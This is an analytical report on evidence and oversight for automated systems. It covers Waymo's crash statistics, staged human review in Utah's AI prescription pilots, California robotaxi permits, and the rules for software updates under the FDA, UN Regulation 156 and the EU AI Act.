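Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's results in its consultation on safety principles, *Automated vehicles*, but acknowledges that they come from one operator and might not hold for others.

### Problems with the human benchmark

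Waymo compares its cars with all the human drivers in the areas where it operates, including drunk and distracted ones. This comparison is right for judging whether its cars have made those streets safer, but it does not show that they meet Britain's "careful and competent" standard, which demands better than average driving. Waymo says it cannot easily calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

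The human figures are also incomplete because people do not report every crash to the police. Waymo adjusts for this in its comparison of injury crashes, using a national estimate that 32% of them go unreported, though the true share may vary by city. Without the adjustment, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the human rate of serious-injury crashes, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on that measure than they are.

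Human drivers also use older cars with fewer safety features. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, with Waymo, tested how much this matters using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

Location matters more. Waymo gives extra weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to adjust for time of day. Its comparison excludes motorways, and the cities it covers get hardly any snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars travel only on city roads Waymo has already mapped. A regulator could accept the comparison for those roads and still refuse to list the same car for motorways.

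A robotaxi has no driver to injure and sometimes travels empty, so it could injure fewer people without crashing less often. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by about as much as crashes with an injury. This is a good response, although the number of people in the car could still affect how many crashes count as serious.

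For other companies, nobody can calculate a crash rate. American rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo had volunteered its driverless mileage. A regulator that keeps a register could fix this by making mileage reports a condition of listing.

### Simulation, track tests and scenario libraries

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other ways to test safety, because they could not drive far enough before putting cars on sale. The main alternatives are faster, but each depends on an assumption that cannot be checked with the rule of three.

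A simulator can test driving software in a million near-collisions without hurting anyone. Waymo recreated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulator reproducing how cars brake and how other people react. Humans had also caused these crashes, so the set would not include kinds of crashes that only software would cause.

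The number of simulated runs can also be misleading. If a program responds the same way every time to the same simulated junction, running that junction 3,000 times provides no more evidence than running it once. Engineers can vary the speeds, the weather and the positions of pedestrians, but they decide by how much.

On a test track, the brakes, tyres and sensors are real, so engineers can check whether the simulator predicted the car's behaviour. But track tests are slow. If a car stops for a dummy pedestrian 30 times out of 30, the upper bound on its failure rate is still about 10%, and that bound applies to a real child only if the car would respond to the child as it did to the dummy.

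A scenario library is a catalogue of situations for testing cars, such as a cyclist swerving around an open car door. Engineers collect these situations from crash records, road recordings and their own analysis of what could go wrong. A shared library lets a regulator give different companies the same tests, and it can include dangers that a car might not meet in years of ordinary driving. To turn the results into an overall failure rate, someone has to estimate how often each situation occurs on real roads, which is impossible for situations missing from the library. As with test images for medical software, the regulator should keep some scenarios secret.

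### When the number is wrong

Suppose a company tests a car at 3,000 junctions with no failures. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate. But 2,970 of the tests took place in daylight and only 30 in rain at dusk. For those 30 tests alone, the bound is about 10%. If a fifth of the junctions the car meets in real use are in rain at dusk, its overall failure rate could be as high as 2%, twenty times the company's reported figure. That figure would be calculated correctly, but for a different mix of conditions from the one the car's users face.

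Software changes cause a similar problem. Suppose a fleet drives 300 million miles without a death, and the company replaces the software every 50 million miles. The current version has driven only 50 million miles, so the upper bound on its death rate is 6 per 100 million miles, about six times the American rate. Adding up all 300 million miles makes sense only if each version is at least as safe as the one before.

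Waymo combines the miles from its different versions, noting that safety researchers often do this and that splitting up the miles would make the results less certain. It relies on separate checks before each release to show that the new version is safe. Combining the miles is reasonable for measuring the service's record so far, but a regulator deciding whether to list the latest version also needs to see the release checks.

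If a car kills someone after 200 million miles, the company may fix the fault and argue that the death is not evidence about the new software. But if it drops the death and keeps the 200 million miles, it is counting only the evidence that helps it. It should either keep both or restart the count from zero.

### Who produces the evidence

Most of the evidence will come from the company, because only it has the sensor records, the simulator and the miles driven. This evidence is therefore useful but hard to trust on its own. Waymo has reduced this problem by publishing its mileage and the official report number of each crash, so other researchers can repeat its calculations. It also publishes its human-driver benchmarks before it has enough miles to use them, which makes it harder to pick a flattering comparison afterwards.

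A regulator can also make dishonesty a crime. Section 24 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes it an offence to give false information, or withhold information, relevant to vehicle safety. Section 25 creates a more serious offence if someone dies or is seriously injured, and sections 26 and 27 cover the liability of individuals, including senior managers. None of these sections is in force yet.

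Making managers personally liable for withholding evidence matters because a large company might treat a fine as a cost of doing business. Cruise, for instance, did not tell regulators everything about how its car dragged a pedestrian in 2023. But liability does little about tests that a company never ran. If a company has never tested its car in fog, it has no bad result to hide, so the regulator has to specify which tests it wants.

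Outside assessors can check the company's work, but they have a conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors often reported that factories were just within the legal limit when their emissions were higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. A vehicle regulator could copy this by choosing the assessor itself and charging the company a fee.

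The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company checks its own product. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to such a failure within four seconds. A 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transport committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

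Government test staff avoid this conflict, but they cannot produce enough evidence themselves. If British driving examiners took an automated car on 100 drives and found no dangerous fault, the car could still commit one on as many as 3% of drives. Examiners are good at finding common faults, such as hesitating at roundabouts. To find rare ones, the regulator's staff would do better to take the company's full test records, including the failed runs, and repeat a random sample of the tests.

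## Approving in stages, from full human review to none

Some evidence about a system appears only once people are using it. A regulator can approve the system in stages to collect this evidence without taking the whole risk at once. At first, a person checks every decision before it takes effect. Later, people check every decision after it takes effect, and finally only a sample. Each step needs a pass mark, or a system could move on merely because time had passed.

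Utah has used this method to let AI prescribe medicines. It publishes its agreements with the companies, so outsiders can see how the stages work.

### The Doctronic agreement

Doctronic is an American company whose chatbot answers health questions. In Utah, its AI also renews prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. Despite the title, the state and the company signed the 12-month agreement in October 2025, and the service started in January 2026.

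Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. For the trial, the state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also relaxed the telehealth rules so that the AI's questions count as taking a patient's history and the AI does not have to keep medical records. Finally, it agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being named as the prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided the physician has no direct contact with the patient.

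This last waiver is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which assures patients that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched". Every renewal has a physician's name on it, but once physicians stop checking renewals before they go to the pharmacy, the name will not show that the physician looked at the case first.

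To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The AI checks a national database for a more recent prescription. It then asks about the dose, the reason for the medicine, side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses and overdue lab tests, and applies clinical guidelines to the answers. If it approves the renewal, the pharmacist receives a prescription marked as coming from an AI.

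The AI must pass the case to a physician if the database shows a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the patient may have a complication from the medicine. It must also do so if the case exceeds a complexity threshold, which the agreement does not define. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

The list of permitted drugs, called the formulary, originally had 192 entries. It covers common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It excludes controlled substances, and the company left out injectable drugs. The state later removed butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

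Doctronic had little direct evidence that its AI could do this job. Its proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by company staff, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care mostly involves new problems, while renewals require someone to notice when an existing treatment is no longer suitable. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in March, criticised the limited evidence and pointed out that the state had planned no independent evaluation, though the state has since started one.

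### What the three phases require

In phase one of the signed agreement, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, physicians review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but only afterwards. In phase three, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Published accounts disagree about how many prescriptions physicians must review in the first stage. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, for example, describes 250 reviews for each class of drug. The signed agreement has 250 in total, but the state later changed it. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after physicians have reviewed 250 prescriptions in that group and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has approved the move. The formulary has at least nine classes of drugs, so if the groups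 match those classes, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

The change is a clear improvement. Under the original rule, if most of the first 250 patients had wanted antacids or blood pressure tablets, the AI could have started sending blood thinner renewals straight to pharmacies after physicians had seen it handle only a few of them.

Accounts of phase two differ as well. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as physician review of a 10% sample. The agreement requires physicians to review all renewals in that phase, and the 10% figure fits phase three. The state's published summary of changes to the contract does not mention phase two.

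A more serious problem is that the agreement sets no numerical pass marks. It lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but not the rate it must achieve. The office must approve the move to phase two, but nobody outside it can tell what result would be too poor for approval.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewing those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second physician looked at the case. Either the first or the second physician accepted 97% of the recommended renewals.

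At these rates, the AI recommended about 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first physician accepted 655 of them and questioned 65. The second accepted about 43 of those 65, leaving 22 that neither physician was ready to approve. Without human review, all 22 patients would have received their medicine. Some of them would probably have been fine, since a missing lab result does not mean the medicine is wrong.

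The 97% figure is biased upward because second physicians looked only at cases that the first had questioned. Their opinions could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer check would also send them some of the cases that the first physician had accepted.

The AI escalated the remaining 28% of requests to a physician. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, physicians thought 69% of these escalations were appropriate and 31% overly cautious. The state said it welcomed caution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it.

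Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, which makes the results hard to interpret. The 95% confidence interval for the 91% figure would run from about 86% to 95% if physicians reviewed 180 recommendations, and from 89% to 93% if they reviewed 1,000.

The physicians also worked for Doctronic. Utah told its medical board in a presentation, *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, but the slides contain no figures to support this. The independent evaluation should help, though its findings do not appear to be public yet.

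An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covered roughly the first three months. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office. Doctronic rated the risk of each disagreement between its AI and a physician, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have strong evidence that the service benefited patients.

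Physicians were still reviewing every renewal in early July 2026, when the company said it expected to move to full automation soon. The agreement's first 12 months ended in late October. It is unconfirmed whether the state has extended the agreement or whether any group of medicines has reached phase two.

### What Legion Health's pass marks prove

Legion Health, an online psychiatry clinic, has a similar agreement with stricter terms. Its AI may renew only non-controlled psychiatric medicines, and only for stable patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care* promises that a clinician will immediately review any patient who shows signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. But TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that the agreement allows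 24 business hours for an urgent case to reach a clinician's queue. With eight-hour days, that could be three working days, which is far too long for someone at risk of suicide.

According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI must agree with clinicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance. It must then agree on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. After that, clinicians check a monthly sample.

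The lowest passing score at the first gate is 246 out of 250, because the score must exceed 98%. Four disagreements in 250 is a rate of 1.6%, but with so few cases the true rate could be roughly 0.4% to 4%. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 3% would still have about a 13% chance of passing. If Legion could try three times with new patients, that chance would rise to about a third, so a regulator needs a rule on repeat attempts.

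The second gate is much harder to pass by luck. The lowest passing score, 991 out of 1,000, is consistent with a true disagreement rate of about 0.4% to 1.7%, and an AI with a true rate of 3% would almost certainly fail. However, clinicians would discover this only after the prescriptions had gone to pharmacies, including about 30 they disagreed with. The first gate therefore has to be strict enough to keep the second stage safe.

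Doctronic's AI would have failed Legion's first pass mark if Utah had applied it, at either 91% or 97% agreement. The comparison is rough, because the two companies treat different patients and may count disagreements differently. Utah has not explained why Legion has a published pass mark and Doctronic does not.

### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI start patients on a new treatment. Nolla Health announced an agreement that allows its app to diagnose and prescribe for mild or moderate acne. The company says this is the first American pilot in which a state regulator has authorised AI to issue initial prescriptions.

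Patients answer questions and scan their faces from five angles. The AI can prescribe only certain treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It cannot prescribe isotretinoin, a stronger acne drug taken by mouth. It must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes how physician review of Nolla's AI prescriptions decreases in stages. In the first stage, two physicians independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, the AI prescribes directly for up to 500 more patients, and a physician reviews every case at least weekly. In the third, physicians check 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect. To advance to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement, no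 serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

The table shows the lowest passing score for each gate and the range of true disagreement rates consistent with that score. For Nolla, the table assumes one prescription per patient.

| Gate | Cases reviewed | Agreement required | Lowest passing score | True disagreement rate (95% interval) |
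| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctronic, end of phase one | 250 per medicine group | No published figure | Unknown | Unknown |
| Legion, first gate | 250 | Over 98% | 246 | 0.4–4% |
| Legion, second gate | 1,000 | Over 99% | 991 | 0.4–1.7% |
| Nolla, first gate | 100 | 95% | 95 | 1.6–11.3% |
| Nolla, second gate | Up to 500 | 95% | 475 of 500 | 3.3–7.3% |

Nolla's pass mark is the lowest of the published ones, even though its AI does the harder task. One defence is that a wrong acne cream usually does less damage than a wrongly renewed psychiatric medicine. The rule against serious adverse events is also less strict than it sounds, because by the rule of three, seeing none in 100 patients is still consistent with a true rate of up to 3%.

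### Agreement with physicians is different from safety

All these pilots mainly measure whether a physician would have made the same decision. The American College of Physicians (2026) told Utah's medical board in June that agreement rates alone do not establish that the system is safe.

The physician reviewing a renewal sees the information the AI collected. If the AI doesn't ask about a new symptom, or the patient forgets to mention one, both the AI and the physician may approve the wrong prescription, and the case will count as agreement. Similarly, a pharmacist points out in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) that the AI cannot measure a patient's blood pressure before it renews lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

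Access to the patient's health records would help. Utah considered making this a condition of the Doctronic pilot, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended only encouraging it. The memo compares the pilot with ordinary medical practice, where clinicians also renew prescriptions without complete records. The comparison is fair, but clinicians who have treated someone for years may remember things that a chatbot has no way to know.

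Reviewers can also become careless. After a physician has approved 200 sensible renewals in a row, the next one will probably get less attention. The state could test for this by adding some deliberately wrong renewals and counting how many the reviewers catch. It could also have some physicians decide cases before they see the AI's recommendation.

An agreement rate also gives every mistake the same weight, as IDx-DR's sensitivity target did. Renewing an antacid for a patient who no longer needs it is usually harmless, while renewing a blood thinner for someone who has started bleeding could be fatal. A separate pass mark for high-risk cases would help, but reviewers would need to see enough of those cases to apply it.

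Some disagreements between the AI and physicians pose little danger. If the AI sends a simple case to a physician, the patient waits longer but still gets a proper decision. Physicians also disagree with one another, so requiring 100% agreement would mean rejecting systems over ordinary differences in medical opinion.

The best evidence would come from comparing patients who used the AI with similar patients who renewed through a clinic, and counting hospital visits, harmful drug interactions and missed doses in each group. Missed doses matter because the main argument for the service is that people become ill when they run out of medicine. Doctronic's agreement requires a review of clinical outcomes only once a year, in phase three, so the AI could be sending renewals straight to pharmacies before anyone has made such a comparison.

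### The medical board's call for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which helps the state license physicians, asked for the Doctronic pilot to be suspended immediately in a letter of 20 April. Eleven of its 14 members signed. They argued that renewing a prescription requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and confirm that the medicine still works.

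The board had learned of the agreement only after it was in place. Its chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, said in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that he and his colleagues found out from the news. This was a serious failure of consultation, particularly as Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its results with the board.

The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied the next day and refused to suspend the pilot, because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer to the worry that patients were in immediate danger, but it did not address the board's main objection, which was to renewing prescriptions without a clinician reassessing the patient. Physicians will also stop checking renewals in advance for each group of medicines that enters phase two.

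Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported suspension in May, arguing that officials were wrong to treat renewals as low-risk paperwork. The state did not suspend the pilot, but it set up a working group with the board that now discusses new proposals. The state also requires approved outside evaluators to examine them. In its presentation to the board, the state asked for help with about 40 proposals.

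### The FDA's position

States regulate medical professionals, while the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of medical practice, which would mean the state regulates it. Other experts think it falls under the FDA's authority because it makes treatment decisions. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* reports that researchers have asked whether it should go through FDA review before patients use it.

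The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Utah can waive only its own rules, and the agreement makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal approval it needs.

If the FDA stays out, the pilot will be the main test of the product. IDx-DR, the eye-screening software, had to meet accuracy targets in a trial with an independent reference standard before clinics could use it. Doctronic's AI started on real patients, with physicians employed by the company checking its work. Those physicians could stop a bad renewal, so phase one was reasonably safe, but it produced weaker evidence than a trial like IDx-DR's.

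### Staged permits for driverless cars

California has used stages for much longer. In 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) introduced permits for testing with a safety driver, and in 2018 it added permits for testing without one. A third permit lets a company offer its vehicles to the public. Robotaxi companies also need permits from the California Public Utilities Commission, which has separate stages for free and paid rides.

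Safety drivers do roughly the same job as Utah's reviewing physicians. California has required companies to report each year how often their drivers took over from the software, but it did not set a pass mark. A company could improve its figure by driving on easier streets or by telling drivers to wait longer before they intervened.

In 2025 the DMV published draft rules that would require 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates above 60 per million miles, about 15 times the human rate in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study of Waymo. A minimum mileage stops companies that have barely tested their cars, but it does not show that a car is ready to drive alone.

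Cars have no good equivalent of Utah's middle stage, in which physicians review prescription renewals after they are issued. A physician who finds a bad renewal the next day can often phone the patient before it does harm, but reviewing a car's driving the next day cannot undo a crash. Regulators can instead limit where and when the cars operate. In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco only between 10 pm and 6 am, on certain streets and at up to 30 mph. In August 2023 it let Cruise and Waymo run paid services across the city at all hours.

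Britain's permits for automated passenger services, available since May 2026, could work in a similar way. A company can test with a safety driver under existing trial rules, then use a permit to carry passengers in a driverless trial. Once the rest of the 2024 Act is in force, the company can apply for authorisation and a place on the register. The Act sets no required mileage or pass mark for moving between these steps, but a permit can include conditions. Ministers could, for example, restrict a service to daylight until the company had shown six months of safe driving.

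Operating successfully under a permit would give the company evidence from British roads, which carries more weight than results from abroad under the draft safety principles, but it would not guarantee a place on the register. Britain has little such evidence so far because London's robotaxis still have drivers.

### Signs that a system moved up too soon

Serious harm is the clearest sign that a system should return to full human review. In Utah's acne pilot, the company must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure to the state within 24 hours. The AI then stops prescribing on its own, and physicians go back to checking every case. The rule is sensible, but a regulator should try to notice problems before anyone is badly hurt.

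A rise in the error rate is an earlier warning, although small samples can miss it. Suppose an AI issues 500 renewals a month and physicians check 10% of them. If 3% of the renewals are wrong, there is a 22% chance that all 50 in the sample are correct. With a 5% sample, the chance is about 47%. Reviewers would find more dangerous mistakes if they checked a larger share of the renewals for high-risk medicines.

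Pharmacists may notice problems that the sample misses, so an increase in the cases they send back deserves attention even if physicians' agreement rates stay high. A sudden fall in the AI's own escalations can also be a bad sign. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found it too cautious. If escalations then fell from 28% of requests to 10%, the AI would be deciding many cases of a kind it had previously left to physicians, and its earlier results would be weak evidence of how well it decides them.

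The mix of cases can change even when the AI stays the same. The AI might pass the first stage of review on patients who take one medicine, then be used by older patients who take eight. The company also hopes to add new medicines, including some for diabetes. The state should require full human review again for those medicines before moving them to later stages.

In San Francisco, some of the warning signs came from outside the companies. Before the commission voted to expand the services in August 2023, the fire department had recorded driverless cars getting in its way dozens of times. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. In October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. A pass mark that counted the fire department's reports might have delayed the expansion, though it could also have held back Waymo, whose later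 safety record was good.

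## Handling software updates

A regulator approves a system based on evidence about one version of its software, but the company will usually want to change the software soon afterwards. Without a rule on updates, the public could use software that nobody outside the company has examined. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, while AI devices keep changing. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) points out that this mismatch is worst for systems that keep learning from the cases they handle.

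### From freezing the software to trusting the company

The strictest rule is to freeze the approved version, as the makers of IDx-DR did during its trial. The system then runs the same software that passed the tests, but its security holes go unpatched, and its accuracy may fall as clinics buy new cameras or see different patients. Freezing therefore suits a six-month trial better than a product that clinics will use for ten years.

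A regulator could require a new application for every change. Officials would spend much of their time reviewing minor changes such as corrected spelling mistakes, and companies would probably save up their fixes and file them together.

Sorting changes by risk is more practical. The maker of a device with a 510(k) clearance needs a new clearance only if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to the intended use. It records smaller changes in its own files. The maker is the first to decide whether a change needs a new clearance, so an honest misjudgement can put an unreviewed version into clinics.

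Under a pre-approved change plan, the maker describes future updates in its original application, along with the tests each one must pass. If the regulator accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without further approval.

The loosest approach is to approve the company's update process and leave individual changes to the company. In April 2026 the FDA rejected a petition based on similar reasoning, in which the radiology software company Harrison.ai asked it to exempt several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that, according to the agency, holding one clearance does not show that a maker is good at developing such software. The FDA had looked at several years of clearances for one type of device and found that it had put every application on hold at some point, in each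 case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those makers already had an earlier authorisation, which is a good reason not to rely on a company's track record alone.

### How the FDA's change plans work

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to accept these plans, which the agency calls predetermined change control plans. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the current edition dates from August 2025 and has the same three parts. Neither edition is binding, so a maker can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

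The plan begins with a short list of specific changes, called the description of modifications. A maker might plan to retrain its model on more data, or to make its software work with more scanners. The maker has to say how often it expects to update, whether software or people will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA will consider plans for fully automatic updates, but suggests that makers limit how far those updates can go.

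A modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker must keep its test data separate from its training data and set the pass marks in advance. It should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If a change fails its tests and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the failure and leave the change out.

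The last part, an impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and the effect of making them all.

The 2024 guidance uses hypothetical examples to show which changes a plan can cover. In one, software helps a primary care clinician assess skin lesions. The plan allows the maker to extend the software to smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but the maker would need a new application to use a heat-sensing camera or to give the analysis directly to patients. A company therefore couldn't use this plan to turn a supervised product into an unmonitored one. A maker that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the device.

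*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to the lung software Fibresolve. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. No patient could appear in both the training and test data, and the makers checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

### How many devices have a plan

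Most new AI devices have no predetermined change control plan (PCCP), but estimates of the share with one vary. Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) authorised between 2023 and 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) authorised in 2024. The consultancy Innolitics counted plans for 12 of 86 devices (14%) in *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

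The 5.4% figure is probably too low. Dabek's team dated the first plan to the third quarter of 2023, but the FDA had authorised a device with one that February. Some public descriptions of the plans are also incomplete. Only 72% of those Dabek's team found had all four elements it looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users.

The February 2023 device, from Caption Health, measures ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. The FDA created a new device category for it but did not add the category to federal regulations until 17 June 2026. The Federal Register order, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), covers software that takes measurements from medical images and has a change plan.

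Makers in this category must document their planned changes, the methods for testing them and the risks. The label must state that the device has a plan, give a version history and the current version's performance, and explain how users will hear about changes. The FDA was worried about inaccuracy, and also that a clinician who doesn't know the software has changed may misread its results.

Manufacturers that use Caption Health's device as the comparison for a 510(k) must by law compare their product with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes made under the plan. Otherwise a new device could get clearance by matching an update the agency had never examined.

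The FDA's public list of AI devices does not show updates made under a predetermined change control plan, so a register of AI systems approved to operate without human monitoring should include the version history in each system's entry.

### Vehicle updates under UN Regulation 156

International vehicle rules rely more on the company's process. *UN Regulation No 156* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) has been in force since 22 January 2021. An approval authority must audit a car maker's software update management system before the maker can get type approval under the regulation. This system is the set of procedures the maker uses to assess, document and deliver updates, whether wirelessly or in a workshop.

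According to *UNECE R156*, a guide by the software company itemis, the maker must work out whether each update affects an existing type approval. If the update only fixes the music player, the maker can record its reasoning and release the update. If the update changes how the car brakes in an emergency, the maker may need an extension of the braking approval, in which the authority checks the change and adds it to the approval. A big enough change needs a new approval.

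The regulation links software to approvals through an identification number, the RXSWIN. UL's *Software update management systems* gives the example of steering software, which comes under UN Regulation 79 and has a number that starts with "RX79", followed by the maker's own code for the software. An inspector can read the number from the car and check it against the approval. The number has to change when an update leads to an extended or new approval, so it may stay the same after a small bug fix. Crash investigators would therefore also need the exact software version.

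Officials are still adapting these rules to cars already on the road. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a French proposal from April 2026 that would let makers apply for separate approvals for the software in new cars and in registered ones. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified the update system and another had approved the vehicle, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. Germany wanted a single authority to do both. Britain objected that an update system covers a maker's whole organisation, so this requirement would have huge consequences for makers that use several authorities.

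An audit of the update system shows that a company has a sensible way of assessing changes, but not that a retrained driving model is safe, so the regulator still needs test results for updates that alter how the car drives. In Britain, the minister would also have to vary the authorisation if an update went beyond the authorised features or places.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documents do not require a new assessment.

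The exception resembles the FDA's change plans, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. A provider might write only that it will "retrain the model to improve accuracy", which would cover almost any change. EU medical device law has no directly equivalent concept, so the same update could presumably need a new assessment under one law and not the other.

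The exception also offers less assurance where no outsider reviews the plan. The FDA reads a change plan before accepting it, but an EU provider that assesses its own system would write the list of permitted changes and decide whether an update was on it.

### Three updates to one listed system

RetinaSort, the invented eye-screening system registered as UM-0042, shows how these rules could work together. Its entry covers only version 4.2.1. Suppose the regulator has since accepted a change plan that lets the maker, Exemplar Retinal, fix minor bugs and retrain the model on new photographs from the same camera. The company now wants to make three changes.

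| Change | Testing due | Does the entry change? | Who decides? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug fix (version 4.2.2): some patients' letters have the wrong clinic telephone number | Standard software tests, plus a rerun of the photographs from the original trial, with identical results for every patient | Yes: version number and history | The company, which notifies the regulator |
| Retrained model (version 5.0) | Sensitivity and specificity in new patients, compared with the original and latest versions, with separate results by age group | Yes: version number, history and evidence summary | The company, if the model passes every test in the plan. Otherwise it keeps the old version or applies to the regulator |
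| New patient group: people who are pregnant | A new clinical trial in pregnant patients, with specialists grading the photographs | Yes, if approved: operating conditions, exclusions and evidence summary | The regulator, after a new application |

The rerun is an easy way to check that a bug fix does nothing else. If one patient's result changes, the company has altered the screening and needs to find out why.

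Suppose the plan requires the retrained model's sensitivity to be no more than two percentage points below that of version 4.2.1, even at the bottom of the 95% confidence interval. The company tests both versions on 400 new patients with the disease. The old version detects the disease in 360 of them (90%) and the new one in 368 (92%). The interval for the difference runs from 0.8 points worse to 4.8 points better, so the new model passes on sensitivity.

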